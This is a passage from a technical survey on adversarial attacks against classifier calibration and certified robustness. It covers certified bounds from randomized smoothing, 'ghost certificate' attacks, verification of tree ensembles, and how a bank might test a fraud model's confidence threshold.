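| Raise | 99.6% | 12.4 | 97.4% | 4.3 |
| Lower if right, raise if wrong | 50.2% | 60.6 | 43.1% | 61.6 |
| Random | 51.4% | 55.8 | 47.1% | 54.9 |

Accuracy stayed the same throughout. Raising the transformer's confidence even improved its calibration, because the network had been underconfident.

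In theory, the third attack could do more damage. If every wrong prediction had a confidence of 1 and every correct one had the lowest possible confidence for a winning class among K classes, 1/K, then a network with accuracy q would have a calibration error of

(1 − q) + q(1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

For the ResNet, this is 99 percentage points, and the attack reached 61. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited number of search steps.

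Low confidence is therefore not a reliable sign that an attacker has changed the label. An attacker could lower the confidence of correct predictions to overwhelm human reviewers, or raise the confidence of a model's natural mistakes to hide them. Raising confidence generally took more queries to the network than lowering it. For ResNet predictions with confidence near 90%, lowering it by about ten points took an average of 8.5 queries, while raising it by up to ten points took 36.5. For the transformer, the averages were 20 and 884.

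These attacks can also be harder to detect than attacks that flip the label. On CIFAR-100, a detector that looks for unusual frequency patterns had an AUROC of 1.00 against the ordinary black-box attack, but only 0.52, close to guessing, against the version that raises confidence. When the attacker used gradients, the detector's AUROC against the confidence-raising version was 0.94.

Obadinma and colleagues tried several defences against the third attack. The table gives results for the ResNet on CIFAR-100.

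| Defence | Accuracy | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 3.4 | 64.3 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 3.5 | 43.1 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 4.8 | 50.4 |
| AAA (adjusts the outputs) | 88.0% | 3.8 | 22.5 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 5.1 | 21.8 |

Temperature scaling calibrated the network on clean images but gave no protection. Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed, moves low confidences into a narrower, higher range. This lowers the calibration error because most attacked predictions are still correct. But it also raises the confidence of predictions that should have low confidence, so it is a poor defence for an operator who wants to use low confidence as a warning.

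Emde and colleagues ran similar attacks on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255. The worst attack raised a standard network's calibration error from 3.7 to 47.2 percentage points. For an adversarially trained network, the worst attack raised it from 9.0 to 13.5. Adversarial training thus limited the damage but made calibration worse before any attack.

### Certified bounds on confidence

Randomized smoothing can limit how far an attacker can move a confidence score. Cohen and colleagues' version counts votes over noisy copies of an input, and Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, average the softmax probabilities instead. If a class has an average probability of e under noise with standard deviation σ, a perturbation of ℓ2 length R can't reduce it below

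Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) − R/σ)

With σ = 0.25, an average of 0.90 stays above 0.81 for changes of up to 0.1 and above 0.61 for changes of up to 0.25. The class can't change as long as the average stays above 0.5.

This bound assumes the worst case, in which the probability is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Kumar and colleagues get a better bound by using the whole distribution of probabilities over the noisy copies:

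1. They choose a series of levels, s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ, and estimate how often the class's probability reaches each one.
2. They apply the formula above to each of these frequencies, which gives the lowest frequency, qⱼ, that a perturbation of length R could produce.
3. They add up the levels, weighted by these frequencies: s₁q₁ + (s₂ − s₁)q₂ + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁)qₙ.

Suppose the network gives a class a probability of 0.55 on every noisy copy. The first bound guarantees that the average stays above 0.5 only for changes of up to about 0.03. The second bound also uses the fact that no copy's probability is below 0.55. With 100,000 copies and the same 0.1% chance of error that Cohen and colleagues allowed, it extends the guarantee to changes of up to about 0.29.

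Kumar and colleagues also compared softmax confidence with certified radius for Cohen and colleagues' classifiers, and found very little correlation. On CIFAR-10, some images had high confidence and a small radius, while on ImageNet, many had low confidence and a large radius. This is only indirect evidence against using confidence to predict robustness, because the radii are lower bounds on the smoothed classifier's robustness. Many ImageNet images also had the largest radius the method can certify, so their radii don't show which of them are more robust.

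Kumar and colleagues point out that a certified bound on confidence doesn't make the confidence accurate. Emde and colleagues therefore tried to certify calibration, for images whose predicted class is already certified. They start with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The score is worst when each correct prediction has its lowest certified confidence and each wrong one has its highest. If a correct prediction's confidence could fall from 0.9 to 0.7, its squared gap would rise from 0.01 to 0.09.

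The calibration error is harder to bound because it depends on how predictions are grouped by confidence, and an attacker can move predictions between groups. Emde and colleagues use an approximate solver to search for the grouping with the largest error. This doesn't give a strict guarantee, since the solver may miss a worse grouping. The result may also overstate the error an attacker can cause, since there may be no real perturbation that produces the grouping the solver finds.

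For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, the estimated worst-case error was 10.9 percentage points at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05, 27.8 at 0.2 and 49.3 at 0.5. Further training on attacks against calibration reduced the error at 0.5 to 41.3 but made little difference at the smaller radii. An attacker may therefore be able to make confidence scores nearly useless even where the predicted class is guaranteed not to change.

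### Wrong predictions with large certificates

If an attacker can't change an input by more than the certified radius, a certificate for the altered input shows that the attacker hasn't changed the prediction. An attacker who can make larger changes can get a certificate for a wrong prediction.

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made changes to images that were large in ℓ2 but smooth and without strong colour shifts, so the images still looked natural. They chose changes that made the classifier predict the same wrong class across noisy copies of an image. The table compares average certified radii for Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers.

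| Images | Noise σ | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong predictions had larger certificates than the ordinary ones at every noise level. The ImageNet results were weaker at the two higher noise levels, but Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the possible wrong classes to save computing time.

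These certificates are all true, but they prove only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a misclassified image has a certified radius of 0.65, the correctly classified original must be more than 0.65 away. A change of that size may still be invisible, because spreading it evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by only three steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

Ghiasi and colleagues also found this problem without smoothing, in CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which certifies predictions by calculating the range of outputs that a perturbation could produce. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 33% of attacked images were misclassified and certified, while 28% to 29% of ordinary images were correctly classified and certified. At 2/255, the paper's table implies that about half of the attacks succeeded, but its text gives roughly 15%.

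Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, asked whether such changes could be imperceptible. They concentrated the changes in particular regions of ImageNet images and obtained certificates for wrong classes with larger radii than those for the original classes.

Certificates can also help attackers by showing which distances they needn't search. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information. The attack found the smallest perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%.

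## Deploying tree ensembles and neural networks

Suppose a bank wants a fraud model to act on its own when its confidence is above 0.95 and to send all other payments to an employee. Before relying on this threshold, the bank should find out how many predictions above it could flip after a small change to the input.

### Which changes are possible

The bank should begin by writing down which features can change, by how much, and whether they would change by accident or because someone wants a different decision. A customer can choose the amount and time of a payment but not the age of the account. An error in a data feed might shift many features slightly at once. These cases need different perturbation budgets, and robustness in one is not evidence of robustness in the other.

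For tabular data, it helps to state each tolerance in the feature's own units. If the model rescales amounts from the range 0 to 10,000 to the range 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 allows the amount to change by up to 100.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, point out that researchers have usually chosen budgets arbitrarily. They propose using the perturbation size at which a solver can flip about 10% of an ordinary random forest's correct predictions. For their six datasets, this gave budgets from 0.00015 to 0.06. The rule helps compare training methods, but it measures how fragile a model is, whereas the bank needs to know how far a payment's features can really move. The rule can also be unreliable. On a fraud dataset, the forests they later trained classified 77% of test inputs correctly, but their predictions were both correct and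 robust at the chosen budget for only 10% of test inputs. Changes of that size could therefore flip 87% of the correct predictions instead of the intended 10%.

### Measuring a sample of confident predictions

Next, the bank samples recent payments at random until it has 300 that the classifier labels with confidence above 0.95. It computes the robust radius of each prediction and counts the radii that are within the budget.

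If small changes can flip a share p of all confident predictions, the chance that a random sample of 300 confident predictions contains none that can be flipped is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.0099. Finding none therefore gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the sample size. The bound rises to 1.6% if one prediction in the sample can be flipped, and to 2.6% if three can.

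Predictions that the verifier leaves undecided should count as flips when the bank calculates this bound. With six undecided predictions and no confirmed flips, the bound is 3.9%.

The bound applies only to payments that arrive in the same way as those in the sample, not to payments that an attacker selects. If a small change could flip 0.5% of confident predictions, a sample of 300 would have a 22% chance of containing no such predictions. A million confident predictions would still include about 5,000 of them, and an attacker who can search for suitable payments needs to find only one.

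The bank should also report the rank correlation between logit margin and radius. The share of flips measures the risk at the current threshold, and the correlation helps to show whether raising the threshold would reduce it. If 10% of the sample can be flipped and the correlation is high, most of the fragile predictions probably lie just above the threshold, and raising it would exclude them. If the correlation is near zero, a higher threshold would send more payments to employees without making the remaining predictions safer.

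The bank can't use the same sample to choose a new threshold and prove that it is safe. If it raises the threshold until 120 predictions and no flips remain, the formula gives a bound of 2.5%. That bound is too low because the bank chose the threshold to exclude the flips it had seen. It needs a fresh sample to test the new threshold, and another whenever it retrains the model.

### Retraining, certifying or asking a person

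If small changes can flip many predictions at every level of confidence, no confidence threshold will help, and the bank should retrain the model to be more robust. If flips are rare but a single one would be costly, the bank can run a verifier on every prediction before acting on it. This also protects against attackers who choose their inputs, as long as their changes are no larger than those the verifier checks.

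Predictions that fail the check, or for which the check times out, can go to a person. How much this helps depends on what the person can see. Someone looking at a photograph of a road sign will read the right speed limit even if an attacker has slightly altered the pixels. But an employee who sees only the numbers given to the model needs independent evidence, such as a call to the customer.

### Training tree ensembles to withstand changes

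Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, train boosted trees on the worst score that a permitted change to the input could produce, instead of the original input's score.

For decision stumps, which are trees with a single split, a program can compute the worst score exactly. Each stump tests one feature, so the total score is a sum of separate contributions from the features. Under an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can change each feature by up to ε, regardless of changes to the others. The program therefore finds the lowest possible contribution from each feature and adds these up. This is consistent with Varshney and colleagues' proof that searching for contradictions is hard even for stumps, because their search also has to find the starting input.

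Deeper trees test several features, so the program adds up the worst leaf value that the input can reach in each tree, which gives a bound like the clique method's. For the robustly trained two-class models, error rates calculated from this bound were within half a percentage point of the exact rates.

On a breast cancer dataset, ordinary boosted trees misclassified 0.7% of test inputs, but perturbations within a budget of 0.3 could raise the error rate to 81.0%. Robust training reduced this worst-case error to 6.6% and left the ordinary error at 0.7%. On a dataset of RNA sequences, with a budget of 0.025, robust training reduced the worst-case error from 37.6% to 21.3% but raised the ordinary error from 3.4% to 6.9%.

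In a model that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s, robust training put nearly all the trees' split thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, while ordinary training put many close to 0 or 1. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, so a tiny change can move a pixel's value across a threshold near those values.

The amount of computation needed for robust training depends heavily on the method. The table shows Gerlach and colleagues' median results for the fraud data, obtained with at most 10,000 examples and one processor core.

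| Method | Accuracy | Correct and robust | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% | 3% | 2.2 s |
| GROOT forest | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s |
| Robust random forest | 76% | 73% | 2.2 s |
| Robust boosted trees | 74% | 41% | 3.1 s |
| Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted stumps | 78% | 78% | 47 min |

The GROOT forest was almost as robust as the boosted stumps and took about a thousandth of the time to train. But with a general-purpose solver, GROOT and robust random forests took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, while verifying the stumps took about a tenth of their training time. Verification time matters during development too, because a developer who tunes a model for robustness has to verify every candidate.

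Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can gain robustness by usually predicting the most common class. A bank should therefore check both a retrained model's robustness and how much fraud it still catches.

### Ensembles that are easy to verify

Developers can also restrict an ensemble's structure to make exact verification fast. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) defines a large-spread ensemble as one in which any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than twice the budget apart. A perturbation can move a feature by at most the budget in either direction, so it can't affect two trees through the same feature.

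Without this condition, attacks on separate trees may conflict. Suppose two trees split the same feature at 10 and 12, the input is 11, and an attacker can change the feature by at most 2. The attacker can flip the first tree's vote by lowering the feature or the second's by raising it, but can't do both. A verifier that checked the trees separately would wrongly report that both votes could flip at once.

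In a large-spread ensemble, attacks on different trees use different features, so the verifier can combine them. For an ensemble that predicts by majority vote, it works in three steps:

1. For each tree that votes for the predicted class, it finds the smallest perturbation that changes the vote.
2. It sorts these trees by the size of that perturbation and selects just enough of the cheapest ones to change the majority. If 60 of 101 trees vote for the predicted class, it selects ten.
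3. It combines the selected perturbations and checks whether the result is within the budget.

The running time is polynomial for any of the usual norms, and grows only slightly faster than the size of the ensemble.

To build such an ensemble, the training program trains an ordinary forest with more trees than it needs. It then adds these trees to the ensemble one at a time, moving conflicting thresholds apart and discarding any tree it can't fix. This procedure can fail, especially for large ensembles, and moving the thresholds may make the ensemble less accurate.

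Boosted trees are harder to verify because their leaves have different values. An attacker may have to choose between a small perturbation that lowers the score slightly and a larger one that lowers it a lot. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that verification still takes polynomial time for ℓ∞, where attacking one tree doesn't reduce the perturbation allowed for the others. For ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, the trees share one limit on total perturbation, and finding the best way to divide it among them is NP-hard. The paper also gives an algorithm for these norms that was fast in its tests.

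The table shows two-class results under ℓ∞. The forests have 101 trees of depth at most six. A range means that the verifier for ordinary ensembles ran out of time on some inputs.

| Model and data | Budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Correct and robust, ordinary | Correct and robust, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, MNIST | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
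| Forest, Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Forest, malware | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Forest, webspam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |
| Boosted, MNIST | 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 75–95% | 97% |
| Boosted, Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 47–89% | 88% |
| Boosted, webspam | 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 61–97% | 96% |

The forests lost between zero and ten percentage points of accuracy. On webspam, the large-spread forest lost nine points of accuracy and gained only one in robustness. The boosted ensembles lost no accuracy under ℓ∞ and at most three points under the other norms tested. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that boosting loses less accuracy because each new tree can compensate for the weaknesses of earlier ones.

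Checking 500 webspam inputs took four seconds for a large-spread boosted ensemble and 36 minutes for an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On MNIST, the ordinary ensemble was sometimes faster to check.

A large-spread ensemble is easy to verify, but its confident predictions aren't necessarily robust. The ten-tree example with thresholds 0.05 apart meets the large-spread condition for budgets below 0.025. Within those budgets, a change can affect only one tree because all ten use the same feature. If every tree used a different feature, an ℓ∞ attacker could affect all ten at once. The bank should therefore run the fast check on each prediction instead of relying on confidence. The condition also depends on the budget, so an ensemble built for 0.01 may not meet it at 0.02.

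### What verifiers can do for neural networks

Whether a user can certify each prediction of a neural network depends on the network's size and training. In the 2026 verification competition, networks in the main track ranged from a few hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. The track's CIFAR-100 classifiers had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Its vision transformers had only about 70,000 and classified only 60% to 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

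The winning tool settled 94% of the problems, but that rate may not hold for ordinary predictions. The people who proposed the problems had removed many easy ones, and some of the networks had been trained with methods that make them easier to verify. Many problems had time limits of about 100 seconds, which is too long for a system that must respond immediately.

An operator could run a fast tool first and use the slow search only on the cases it leaves open. One entry, SuperSimple, only runs an attack and then tries to prove robustness with quick bounds on the network's outputs. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 1,551 of the 3,373 problems, or 46%.

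Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winner, none from the second-place tool and 94 from the fourth-place tool. They hope eventually to require a tool that reports that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction to supply a proof that others can check. Until then, a user can reduce the risk by running two independent verifiers.

The competition also adopted a new format for stating problems. Unlike the old one, it can directly describe several runs of the same network, which is necessary to prove a confidence threshold for the whole input space.

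### A cheap check with a limited error rate

Randomized smoothing can certify individual predictions of networks too large for exact verification, but it needs to run the network thousands of times per input. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace most of this computation with a confidence threshold and call the result a proxy certificate.

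The method first runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. It also adds random noise to each image once and records the network's confidence on the noisy copy. It then chooses the lowest confidence threshold for which

(1 + u)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ)

Here n is the number of images, and u is the number that lack a full certificate but have a noisy confidence above the threshold. The error level is α, the ℓ2 budget is r and the standard deviation of the noise is σ. For each new image, the system adds fresh noise, runs the network once and approves the prediction if the confidence is above the threshold.

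The right-hand side is smaller than α because an attacker may perturb the new image to make approval more likely. The smoothing theorem limits how much a perturbation of size r can raise the chance of approval, so the method allows for that increase in advance.

With α = 0.05, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, the right-hand side is 0.027. If n is 500, at most 12 images without a full certificate may pass the threshold. At r = 0.5, only one may pass. At r = 0.75, the right-hand side is less than 1/501, so no threshold qualifies. A version that sets the threshold using 20,000 noisy copies per image can reach this radius.

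For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the full certificate covered 70.1% of images at r = 0.14, and the proxy approved 56.1%. At r = 0.5, these figures fell to 54.7% and 29.0%, respectively. The proxy needs one run of the network instead of 1,950, but the system still takes the predicted class from a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total falls from 2,000 runs to 51.

Under the guarantee, on average, at most 5% of inputs will be approved with a prediction that an attacker has flipped. If the system approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of the approved predictions could be flipped. In the test at r = 0.14, the false-approval rate was 2.3% of all inputs. Unlike the conformal rule for six mild changes, this guarantee covers every perturbation within the budget, but it assumes that the original images come from the same source as those used to set the threshold. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who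 selects unusual originals. The error rate can also be higher for some classes.

Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for tasks that can tolerate a limited error rate, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate. For the second task, the system ran the full certificate only on images that the proxy rejected. The system approved 72.4% of images and took an average of 829 runs per image. An operator could then send the remaining 27.6% to a person.

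### Beyond a robustness score on a test set

A robustness score can depend on which inputs happen to be in the test set. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tree that has a robustness of 0.7 on one test set and 0.4 on another with almost the same inputs. The second score is lower because more of that set's inputs lie near a boundary.

They propose a stricter measure called resilience. A model is resilient at an input if its prediction there is correct and robust, and if no permitted change can flip the prediction for any input in a chosen neighbourhood. In their example, both test sets have a resilience of 0.4.

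If the same norm defines the neighbourhood and the permitted changes, resilience is equivalent to robustness with a larger budget. With a neighbourhood of radius 0.02 and a perturbation budget of 0.01, a correct prediction is resilient exactly when no change within 0.03 can flip it. A user who has already computed exact robustness radii can therefore determine resilience without another analysis. Resilience adds more information when the two kinds of change differ, for example when test inputs vary in every feature but an attacker can alter only two.

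Resilience can replace a robustness score that might reflect a lucky test set, but it doesn't remove the need to choose a budget, and it gives no assurance about inputs far from the test set.

To calculate resilience, Calzavara and colleagues' program finds parts of the input space where no permitted change can flip a tree ensemble's prediction. Instead of using a confidence threshold, a system could act only on inputs inside these regions. This would guarantee that every prediction it acts on is robust, even when an attacker chooses the input. But the program may miss some safe regions, so the system could reject some robust predictions.

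Robustness quantification, a method from 2025, perturbs the model's probability distribution and leaves the input unchanged. It measures how far the distribution could be from the truth before the predicted class would change.

For example, take a model that assigns a probability to every combination of input and class. Suppose a share δ of the model's distribution could be replaced by any other distribution. In the worst case, the replacement puts all of its probability on the same input with the runner-up class. The prediction survives if

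δ/(1 − δ) < P(x, a) − P(x, b)

where a is the predicted class and b is the runner-up. With two classes and a confidence of 0.95, an input that makes up 10% of the data has a gap of 0.095 − 0.005 = 0.09, so the prediction survives if δ is below 8.3%. For an input that makes up 0.1% of the data, the limit is only 0.09%. The two predictions have the same confidence, but a much smaller error in the model could change the second.

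This kind of measure can help an operator find predictions that depend on scarce or outdated data, but it can't replace a robust radius. A loan model might confidently accept applicants aged 30 and reject those aged 31, with plenty of data for both. Each prediction could withstand a large error in the distribution, but changing an applicant's age from 30 to 31 would still flip the prediction.

### The two kinds of model compared

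| | Neural networks | Tree ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| How confidence arises | Softmax of the logits; it changes continuously with the input | Sigmoid or softmax of summed leaf values in boosted trees, average of the trees' probabilities in forests; it jumps at thresholds |
| Exact check of one prediction | Feasible for many small and medium-sized networks, though some checks time out | Often feasible, but it can take from milliseconds to over an hour; fast for large-spread ensembles |
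| Use of a threshold before any test | None as a safety check | None as a safety check |
| Use after measuring a sample | Estimating how often ordinary predictions can flip, and choosing which to check first if the rank correlation is high | The same, but many inputs may share one score |
| Use against an attacker who selects inputs | Only with a threshold proved for the whole input space | Only with a threshold proved for the whole input space; otherwise check each prediction |

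Tree ensembles have an advantage on tabular data because a bank can often check exactly whether each prediction is robust before acting on it. They do much worse on photographs. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Andriushchenko and Hein's robust trees classified 41.5% of test images correctly, and 25.3% were both correct and certified. One of the convolutional networks from the 2026 competition reached 57.2% and 35.5% at the same budget. Even with that network, an operator who acted only on certified predictions would have to handle more than half of the images another way.
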